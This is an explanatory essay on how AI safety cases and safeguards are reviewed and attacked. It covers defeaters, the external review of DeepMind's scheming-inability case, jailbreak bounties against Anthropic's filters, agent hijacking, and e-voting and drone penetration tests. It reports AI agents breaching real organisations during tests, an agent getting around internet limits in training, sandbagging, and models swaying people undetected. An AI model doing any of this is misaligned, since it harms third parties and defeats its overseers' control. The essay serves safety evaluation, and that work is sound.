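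Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because people rarely write down the step from evidence to claim. Goodenough and colleagues therefore make the writer state that step as a rule. In their example, about a medical device's keypad, the rule is that if a design review finds no ambiguous markings, the markings are unambiguous. Once someone has written that down, it is fairly obvious that a careless review wouldn't find ambiguous markings either.

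### Removing doubts one at a time

In eliminative argumentation, the writers list every reason they can think of to doubt the claim and then try to remove each one with evidence, gaining confidence in the claim as they do. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes asking its engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe, so that their bias helps them find flaws.

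Suppose three testers each spend 100 hours on the chat filter, and none gets a full answer to more than one of the ten forbidden questions. The company and its reviewers list five doubts.

| Defeater | Kind | What the company did | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has already published a method that works | Rebutting | Tried every public method it could find, and none worked | Yes |
| The testers attacked an older version | Undermining | Checked the logs, which show the current version | Yes |
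| The marker missed some full answers | Undermining | Had a second specialist mark all the answers again | Yes |
| The testers spent most of their hours waiting for replies | Undercutting | Checked the logs, which show steady work | Yes |
| Real attackers are more skilled than the testers | Undercutting | Nothing yet | No |

Goodenough and colleagues would write the company's confidence as 4|5, which they read as "four out of five" but insist is not a fraction. It doesn't mean the company should be 80% confident. Suppose the first four doubts are gone completely, there is a 50% chance that real attackers are more skilled, and the claim has a 60% chance of being false if they are. The company should then be 70% confident (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). If the chance that attackers are more skilled were only 2%, the company should be about 99% confident, but the score would still be 4|5.

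The score also depends on how people word the list. If the reviewers split the second doubt into one about an older filter and one about an older model, they can use the logs to remove both, and the score rises to 5|6, or 83%, although nobody has learned anything. A conscientious reviewer who adds three doubts lowers it to 4|8 without making the filter worse. A company that took the fraction seriously would have a reason to list many trivial doubts and discourage serious ones.

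In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report, Graydon (2016) traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it more strictly. Cohen ranked the circumstances that might refute a type of hypothesis, starting with the most likely to do so, and made each test include all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed the fourth test was better supported than one that passed only the third, but he denied that anyone could say by how much. Safety engineers use the notation without the ordering. Graydon recommends renaming their version and warning people that its validity still needs careful study.

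In Cohen's scheme, repeating a test can expose a mistake in the earlier result, but only a test in new circumstances can raise the rank. Thirty more testers like the first three would not reduce the fifth doubt, while one highly skilled tester might remove it. Goodenough and colleagues care less about the score than about the remaining doubts, because a manager can examine those and decide whether they deserve more work.

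Assigning a probability to each part of a safety argument lets a company calculate its confidence in the whole, but the results are discouraging. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, a company would need to be 99.3% confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and they doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and a company with several separate arguments for the same claim might reach higher overall confidence.

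### Where to look for doubts

Reviewers tend to look for the mistakes they know. To widen the search, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument, from published cases into seven categories. One is logical fallacies, such as concluding that a drone's battery will last eight minutes because it lasted through two one-minute flights. Another is changes in the surroundings, such as stronger wind than planned, and a third is bad evidence, such as tests without turbulence. The list is a sensible prompt once reviewers have written down their own doubts. But it draws on only six safety arguments, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on published cases may cause people to overlook new kinds of risk.

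A language model can produce doubts about a safety case, called defeaters, much faster than a person can. In a 2024 study, two safety experts scored 171 machine-written defeaters for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They gave each defeater zero to two points for describing the flaw, for locating it and for explaining why it mattered. One defeater was the objection that the collider's operators relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss.

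Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-analysed the scores. Both experts liked most of the explanations. In the cruise-control case, one gave full marks to 55 of 75 explanations and the other to 50. But they gave the same score to only 42 (56%), and chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. They agreed somewhat better about where a flaw lay. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and their best result was 0.44. Kappa tends to be low when both judges give most items the same high mark, so the experts may have disagreed less than it suggests.

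Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to do the scoring, but it learned from the experts' marks, so a company can't use it to determine which expert was right. Neither the experts nor the software scored whether a doubt was true or how much harm it could lead to, which are the things a company most needs to know. A language model is therefore useful for lengthening the list of doubts, as long as somebody who knows the system decides which ones to pursue.

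Someone also has to maintain the list of doubts. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to set out sixteen requirements for recording a defeater. A good record gives the source of the doubt, the version and component it concerns, why it matters, and any risk that remains after the repair. It also keeps the doubts that the team rejected, with the reasons, so that a later reviewer can reopen them if circumstances change. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet tested whether they help other people.

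### A procedure for the review

Stephen Barrett, who led the work on confidence, later tried out a full review with another team. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend roughly these steps:

1. **Read alone.** Each reviewer writes down doubts before hearing anyone else's, so that the first person to speak doesn't steer the rest.
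2. **Fix the scope.** The team asks which decision the safety case supports, and whether the top claim specifies the system, the harm and the other things a testable claim needs.
3. **Model the system.** They draw the AI model together with its tools, memory, filters and human supervisors, and mark which parts the evidence covers.
4. **Trace routes to harm.** They work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and only then compare their routes with the developer's.
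5. **List defeaters.** Two people take separate branches of the tree and then criticise each other's lists.
6. **Weigh the evidence.** For each result, they ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
7. **Write a counter-case.** They set out a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.
8. **Let the developer answer.** The developer may remove a doubt, accept it or change the system, and the reviewers respond.

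The order can save a lot of work. Barrett's team noticed many of the main problems on first reading. If they had been in close contact with the developer, they could have sent the case back immediately and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The case they reviewed came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers published it in 2025. It concerned scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm this way when the company used it internally. To do so, the model would need both situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and how people are using it, and exploiting that knowledge) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked them. In outline:

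severe harm requires awareness **and** stealth; the model lacks awareness **or** stealth; therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, so a critic has to attack one of the first two statements. Six reviewers did so, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

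They had trouble even establishing what DeepMind was claiming.

| Term | What the reviewers could not find out |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | How large a harm had to be. They set their own threshold of $1bn in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident |
| AI model | Whether this meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Internal deployment | Whether this meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
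| "Basic" awareness and "top human-level" stealth | Exactly where either level began |
| Oversight | Who would check the model's work, and how quickly they could stop it |
| Duration | What would end the claim's validity, beyond a loose reference to successor models within four months |

The top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, was also broader than the argument, which covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to release the model or had published it as exploratory research.

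Next, the reviewers drew a model of the system as DeepMind might use it. It had eleven components, including the people who approve tasks and the software that monitors them. DeepMind's tests had covered only one, the language model. The reviewers then looked for routes to harm. In one, an AI model writes monitoring code with a small blind spot, and a later model exploits it. In another, which can happen without a misaligned AI, staff gradually hand over so much work that nobody understands the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

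#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind argued that causing severe harm would require top human-level stealth, because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2bn or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460m. Both accidents happened without stealth, because people had access to an important system and the normal checks failed.

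The CrowdStrike outage clearly refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1bn threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could reply that a saboteur has to get past colleagues who would stop him if they understood what he was doing. But a saboteur whose change looks like an ordinary mistake may not have to hide much. DeepMind would need to narrow the claim or explain why its own checks would catch a change like CrowdStrike's.

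#### Weighing the tests

The reviewers judged each test by comparing two probabilities:

strength of evidence = P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false)

They published no figures because they thought any numbers would be too subjective, but an invented example shows the idea. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail a test 95% of the time. A model with it might still fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the task also takes skill with software tools. Failure is then about 1.6 times as likely without awareness, so a reviewer who was 50% confident that the model lacks awareness should be only 61% confident after seeing it fail.

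More tests help only if they differ enough from each other. DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. Of the five tests of stealth, they found only two informative. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The two people who did this weighing found it a good discipline, though its outputs were not directly useful.

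#### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case was that DeepMind's tests could not support its conclusion. The tests were narrow and could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. DeepMind had admitted this possibility but offered no argument against it.

The second objection was to the comparison between supervising an AI model and supervising an employee. An AI model can work faster than people can check its work, and many copies can make the same mistake. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

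In the third, the reviewers argued that testing a product is never enough for a decision this serious. A company also has to show that it controls changes between versions, that neither people nor the model can tamper with the tests, and that managers will maintain oversight when it becomes expensive. Airlines and nuclear operators have to provide this kind of evidence as well as test results.

#### How much weight the review deserves

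Barrett and colleagues found the structure clear and the tests thoughtful, and they praised DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly and listing many of the defeaters itself. They also thought DeepMind had chosen a sensible claim, since it is easier to show that a model can't do something than that it has no tendency to do it. They blamed the gaps on the state of the field and worried that public criticism might discourage other companies from publishing.

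They also stated the limits of their work. A counter-case shows that an argument fails to justify its conclusion, not that the model will do severe harm. They judged DeepMind's case by the standard for deploying a system, which may be unfair if DeepMind intended the case as research. They completed only one round, without the exchange that a full review should include.

One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they applied, and some of their complaints are that DeepMind departed from the method's rules. Those complaints matter less than the CrowdStrike example or the nine near-identical tests, which would be problems under any method. It also seems telling that a part-time team found these problems using only published documents.

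### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Barrett and colleagues name METR's reviews of Anthropic as the closest earlier work. METR reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Both reports set out Anthropic's reasons for thinking its models were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR had closer contact with Anthropic than Barrett's team did and could ask about unpublished material. It broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but criticised parts of the reasoning.

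METR could therefore give an opinion on the risk itself, whereas Barrett's team could judge only whether the published argument was good enough. But anyone can check the team's criticisms against DeepMind's paper, while METR's readers have to trust its judgement of things they can't see. A company that wants both benefits could publish as much of the case as possible and show the rest to a few reviewers.

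### Prizes for disproving an idea

Outsiders can attack a safety argument before anyone has built the system. In March 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to AI alignment was doomed. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. In Christiano's approach, a person answers hard questions with help from many copies of an AI assistant, developers train a better assistant to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. Critics could object, without running an experiment, that a small fault in one assistant might grow with each cycle.

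Christiano judged the entries himself, based on how convincing he found them. He was well placed to tell new objections from old ones, but he also had the most to lose by accepting them.

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had since founded, reversed the roles in the contest, so that outsiders proposed solutions and the Center looked for counter-examples. The problem concerned an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, and the system might know that it is gone. Outsiders had to propose a way to train the system to report what it knows, rather than what a person watching the camera would believe.

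An obvious proposal is to reward the system for answers that people judge correct. The counter-example is a system that learns to predict what people will think. It answers correctly as long as people can see what is happening, so it scores perfectly in training, but it answers wrongly when the camera shows something false. The Center treated any plausible failure of this kind as grounds to reject a proposal, even if the failure seemed unlikely. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 smaller awards. Nobody won the maximum of $50,000, and the problem remained unsolved.

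Looking for counter-examples is a quick way to discard bad ideas, since finding a good one may take an afternoon and a failed experiment may take months. It can also be too strict, because it can reject an idea over a failure that would never happen. And an idea may survive only because the judges didn't think of the right counter-example. Still, companies could borrow the rule that a critic must describe a specific way for the design to fail, because engineers can test and repair that but can do very little with a general feeling that the design is unsafe.

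### The Nimrod safety case

All this effort is wasted if nobody reads the result. The Nimrod whose safety case Haddon-Cave judged virtually worthless caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel leaked onto a very hot pipe. All fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the safety case in the two years before the crash. In his 2009 report, Haddon-Cave called preparing it the best opportunity to find decades-old design flaws.

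Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record was weak evidence that a rare combination of leak and heat wouldn't occur, but people who found it convincing saw the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had listed "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear when it handed the work over to the Ministry of Defence.

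The project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved the work without properly checking it. A reviewer could have seen the problem simply by counting the open hazards and asking why the case was supposedly complete. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but it was not trying to find faults, and the Ministry's own team did not press it to.

### Whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues found little evidence that a good safety case would have helped the Nimrod. Safety cases take money and time that engineers could spend on other precautions, or on following detailed rules for their industry, so they are worthwhile only if they do more good than the alternatives. Most of the evidence consists of interviews and success stories, which Habli and colleagues consider little better than anecdotes. A proper trial would be very expensive, because a company would have to develop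 the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

They suggest that researchers instead watch engineers at work and compare rival explanations of what a safety case does. One possible explanation is that the finished document matters less than the understanding engineers gain by writing it. If so, a company that has consultants or a language model write its safety case would lose much of the benefit, even if the document passed review.

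## Attacking the working system

In 2010, one careless line of code let four people from the University of Michigan take over an internet voting system that Washington, D.C., was about to use. Reviewers of the written safety argument would probably have missed the error.

### The steps of a live test

A company that wants to test its chat filter could proceed like this:

1. Engineers build a copy of the service with the same filter, settings and surrounding software, but without real customers' data. Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system, has outsiders attack an identical copy and simulates a whole vote on it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).
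2. The company and the attackers take the rules of engagement from the review contract and add who can halt the test. The company then leaves the filter unchanged until the round ends, so that everyone knows which version the results describe.
3. In the first round, attackers get only what a customer gets. As in the bank tests, the company doesn't tell the staff who watch for misuse.
4. In the second round, attackers receive the design, the code and a list of known weaknesses.
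5. A separate computer, out of the attackers' reach, records every attempt and when it happened.
6. Someone who did not find the flaw reproduces each reported break from written instructions, and an umpire compares it with the break criterion.
7. Engineers look for the cause of each break and repair everything that shares it.
8. The same attackers try the repaired version, since they know best where the repair might be weak. Newcomers then try it too.

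The round without hints has to come first because people can't forget a design once they have seen it. A company in a hurry can run both rounds at once with separate teams.

The records are also the best evidence of how hard people tried. Anthropic estimated the hours worked in its 2024 bounty from participants' activity on the system, and calibrated the estimate with a paid survey. In later tests, it counted only the attempts of people who had more than 5% of their requests blocked by its filters, because others might have joined to use the model for something else.

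### Why attacks must adapt

When a filter blocks an attacker, he tries something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the particular defence to design the attack, then revises it as the defence responds. A company that tests its filter only on a fixed collection of known attacks does not learn how well the filter handles attackers who keep changing their approach.

Suppose the filter stops 99% of such a collection. If every new variation had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. Many variations fail for the same reason, which makes the attacker's task harder, but the attacker also learns from each failure what to try next.

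In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its improved filters had reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Within ten days it also reported that four participants in its public challenge had got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The two results are compatible because the participants, unlike the machine-written attacks, could adapt to the filters.

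In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published AI defences with adaptive attacks, which got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never worked.

Fixed collections are still useful because engineers can run one in an hour to check that a change hasn't weakened the filter, and everyone who runs it gets comparable results. Adaptive attacks are slow and depend on who carries them out, so two companies that hire different attackers can't easily compare their filters. But engineers who rely only on a fixed collection may end up fitting the filter to those cases. Anthropic concluded from its own experience that regular attacks by people remain essential.

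### Washington's internet-voting trial

Washington, D.C.'s elections board wanted to let overseas voters return their ballots online in November 2010. It published the system's code, opened a mock election in late September and invited anyone to attack the system. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe their attack in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*.

Within 48 hours of the system going live, the Michigan team had almost complete control of the election server. They replaced all the votes already on it, set it to replace later votes too, and could tell how nearly every voter had voted. They also removed the traces of their work from the server's records. Finally, they made the page that thanked people for voting play their university's fight song.

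The officials took about another 36 hours to respond. Their intrusion-detection system had not detected the attack, and they learned of it after someone on a mailing list asked "does anyone know what tune they play for successful voters?" They suspended the trial five days early, citing "usability issues", and dropped the plan to accept ballots online. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot and mail it back.

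The board was right not to just fix the faulty line and carry on, even though a programmer could have corrected it in a minute. Mistakes that small can occur almost anywhere in such a system, and the officials now knew that they might not notice someone exploiting the next one. They also had no independent record of the votes to check the server against, so an altered result might have stood.

The test was also flawed. The board announced the starting date only three days in advance and left it unclear whether participants had legal protection. When the Michigan team looked at the server's records, they saw only a handful of simple attempts by other testers. If the team's four members had not taken part, the board might well have reported that the public had tried and failed to break in. The board had also planned to open the real system three days after the test was due to end, which would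 have left little time to study a less obvious attack. Schneier, the cryptographer, wrote in *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System* that his main worry about such contests was that people would read meaning into a good result.

Some observers objected that access to the code gave the team an unrealistic advantage. Wolchok and colleagues answered that a determined attacker could get the code anyway by bribing or threatening an insider or breaking into a developer's computer. Researchers can't do these things in a test, so giving them the code makes the test more realistic.

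### What the Swiss learned from reading the code

Swiss authorities decided that any "completely verifiable" voting system must go through an intrusion test before its first use. Verifiable here means that people can check mathematically whether someone has altered the votes, without having to trust whoever runs the computers. From 25 February to 24 March 2019, about 3,200 people attacked Swiss Post's new system, with rewards for those who found flaws. A committee from the federal government and the cantons supervised the test. Meanwhile, other researchers read the source code, which Swiss Post had published. The figures that Swiss Post released afterwards are strikingly different:

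| | Attacks on the running system | Reading the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Reports accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical flaws | 0 | 3 |

Nobody broke into the system or changed a vote, but on 12 March the government learned that researchers had found a serious flaw in the code. According to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*, the flaw did not let anyone into the system, but it meant that tampering with the votes could go undetected. Anyone who saw only the first column would have thought the system was ready.

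The intrusion test was poorly suited to finding this flaw, because only someone who already controlled part of the system could exploit it, and the participants started outside and never got in. Yet verifiability matters most when the person tampering is an insider, perhaps a Swiss Post employee. The readers could examine that situation without breaking in.

Another flaw affected the system that some cantons were already using, so they could not use that system for the vote on 19 May 2019. The Swiss Federal Chancellery commissioned independent reviews of the system and announced that it would reassess how it certified and authorised such systems. In 2021 Swiss Post published the main parts of a new version, which independent specialists examined for the government. The company held another public intrusion test in 2022, and nobody got in. Three cantons began using the new system in June 2023.

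Swiss Post has continued both kinds of scrutiny. Since 2024 it has offered up to 250,000 francs to anyone who can manipulate votes undetected, five times its top reward for other critical flaws. In July 2026, years after the first cantons started using the system, outsiders submitted 85 reports in just under three weeks. Swiss Post confirmed six and rated one flaw "high".

### Attacking drones from the inside

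In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for an attempt to build vehicle software that hackers could not exploit. The project, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), relied on formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets a written specification. Professional attackers tested a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

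The attackers began with the original software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that they had six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code and found serious flaws in every vehicle. They took control of the quadcopter in flight. They broke into the helicopter's software within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues). DARPA recounts that Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune. Without this first round, nobody could have known whether the attackers' later failures were due to better software or to their own lack of skill.

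The engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and gave it back to the attackers for another six weeks. The attackers again had all the code and design documents, but this time they could not break in by radio.

The next test was harder. The engineers had divided the computer that handled communications and flight plans into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary camera program that nobody had proved safe. The attackers started with administrator control of the camera compartment and tried to get out of it. After six weeks they still could not disrupt the flight. In one demonstration, they attacked from that compartment while the quadcopter was in the air and destroyed the camera program, but the aircraft kept flying.

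This tested the claim that one broken part would not make the rest fail, without requiring the attackers to break that part first. An AI company can use the same idea without a mathematical proof by switching off the filter for a group of testers and checking whether the staff who monitor accounts still catch them.

The engineers stated the limits of their results. They assumed that the hardware worked correctly and left physical attacks out of scope. They accepted that an enemy could jam the radio, and that an impostor with an operator's credentials could give the aircraft any order. In the helicopter, the attackers assessed only the parts that the engineers had rebuilt. Proofs also take a lot of work. The software that kept the compartments apart had about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write and another eleven to prove correct.

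A proof can also rest on a false assumption. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a program that translates source code into computer instructions and that its designer had proved correct. Researchers who tested it with randomly generated programs found errors, all of them in parts the proof did not cover or in its assumptions about the hardware. The proven part did much better than comparable unproven programs, but checking the proof again would not have revealed those errors.

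### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published an unusually long series of attacks on one kind of AI safeguard, filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. For the 2024 bounty, it invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None won the full prize, although nine got adequate answers to more than six of the ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, or roughly $20 per estimated hour.

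The questions varied in difficulty. Four reports contained an adequate answer to the hardest question, and more than thirty contained one to the easiest. A company could therefore make its filter look better or worse by choosing different questions. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

The public challenge of February 2025 drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four of them passed all eight questions, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. All four finished on the sixth or seventh day, so a five-day challenge would have ended before anyone passed all eight.

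Participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not change the filters during the week. The automatic grader made mistakes, mostly by refusing to grade harmful answers, but correcting them would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

Anthropic kept testing, found new ways past its filters, and rebuilt the filters several times. It now counted any attack that got adequate answers to more than five of eight questions as a serious break. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had complained that the first bounty was designed to find only universal jailbreaks, when partial ones were worrying too.

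| Filter system | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, tested again | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Filter that judges each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Version for general use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

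The four complete breaks of the earlier design took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only complete break of its successor took 100. Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last version and found their only serious break after 30 hours. One break is too few to show that this version is stronger than the one before it.

The zero for the third system is misleading. Anthropic discloses in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty attracted people willing to work for a prize, and its result did not hold for a more determined group. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but it should have put the disclosure beside the main result.

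Refusals of ordinary requests fell much further than the number of breaks. The latest version refuses about 500 per million, compared with about 440,000 for the prototype in the first bounty. Anthropic measured the newer figure by running the filter on a month of real traffic.

### What government testers found

Government testers found weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. They found those in Anthropic's filters both before and after launch. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but it restructured the whole safeguard in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack and left similar ones working. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

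OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two rounds of tests. In July 2025 the American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. At first they thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

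A company that rates each flaw separately would probably have ranked these two near the bottom. Whoever confirms the findings in a live test should therefore ask what an attacker could do with several of them together. It took people who knew both ordinary software security and AI to see how these two flaws could be combined.

The British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, while the company prepared to release ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some filters, corrected how it enforced its rules, and closed gaps in the product that let harmful material through without being checked by any filter.

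By the end, the British testers thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. They could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, and it expects that an ordinary attacker who set off so many alarms would be banned. That is plausible, but how much a ban would hinder attackers depends on how easily they can open another account. Both companies chose what to publish about these tests, so the public record may leave out flaws they found embarrassing or could not fix.

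### Restricting the attackers

OpenAI gave its testers an easier task than a criminal would face. Sponsors can also make the task harder, and may do so during a test once the attackers start to succeed.

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held a war game called Millennium Challenge to test new ideas about how American forces should fight. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. The Command said beforehand that the enemy side, led by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, would be free to win. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats. Within minutes he had sunk 16 or 19 American ships, depending on the account.

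The organisers refloated the ships and continued the game. They told Van Riper to leave some of his air defences where American forces could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained publicly that the rest followed a script.

The sponsor had a reasonable defence, because thousands of real troops were taking part on a fixed schedule and ending the game after the first battle would have wasted nearly all of the exercise. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving the simulated dead gave the military almost two more weeks of experiments. Defenders also said that the simulation had placed the fleet unrealistically close to the enemy's boats. An admiral at the Command denied that anyone had rigged the result, and said Van Riper had been free in some parts and constrained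 in others so that the exercises could go ahead.

Restarting was sensible, but a victory after the restart could not show that the American plan would have beaten an unrestricted opponent. According to Micah Zenko's 2015 account, *Millennium Challenge*, the Command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions had eventually scripted the outcome. An organiser in the same position should record the first defeat as a result, announce the new rules and report the second part separately.

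Companies may also restrict attackers in less visible ways, such as forbidding a technique after it works, limiting the number of attempts, or allowing attacks only in English. For each restriction, the organiser should ask whether a real attacker would obey it. If not, the restriction needs another justification, such as protecting bystanders, and the final report should state what the attackers were not allowed to try. The HACMS engineers did this when they excluded jamming and physical attacks.

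### Keeping the test contained

An authorized attack can still harm people who did not agree to it. On the Washington test server, the Michigan team found a 937-page file containing the letters sent to real voters, including the codes they needed to vote. The real election was due to open within days, too soon to mail new codes. The team also gained control of network equipment that officials later said was unrelated to the trial. The equipment was in the same building, due to be installed in the city's main network.

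At the same time, the team noticed strangers trying to guess passwords on the equipment, with attempts coming from Iran, China, India and New Jersey, and blocked them. These were probably the kind of routine attack that anything connected to the internet faces, but a test system with known weaknesses could give attackers a way in.

Using AI agents as the attackers adds another difficulty, because they may not stop at the intended boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents went back to April, and that malware from one model ran on 15 systems.

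Anthropic began analyzing what had happened and planned an independent review with METR. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Those measures did not solve the problem for OpenAI. On 20 September, one of its agents got around limits on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. A pause prevents further accidents while it lasts, but the next test is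 safer only if engineers have fixed the access limits by then.

An organiser can start by removing real passwords and personal data from the copy and blocking every outside connection that the test doesn't need. Telling an AI agent to stay inside the test is not enough, since the instruction may be unclear or the agent may not follow it. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it at all hours and have the phone numbers of any organisations the test might reach. Before the main attack, a separate team should spend a day or two trying to get out of the test environment.

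## What it shows when nobody breaks the design

If reviewers finish without breaking a design, the design may be strong, but the reviewers may also have been unskilled, short of time or looking in the wrong place. How much the company can conclude depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a serious flaw if there was one.

### When passing a test counts as evidence

In the lecture *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child but easily explained the case with his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler could now add this case to the thousand. Adler could have explained any behaviour in the same way, so none of his cases could have counted against the theory. Einstein's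 theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would seem to shift by a definite amount, and astronomers who photographed an eclipse that year might have found no shift. Popper concluded that evidence should count for a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it.

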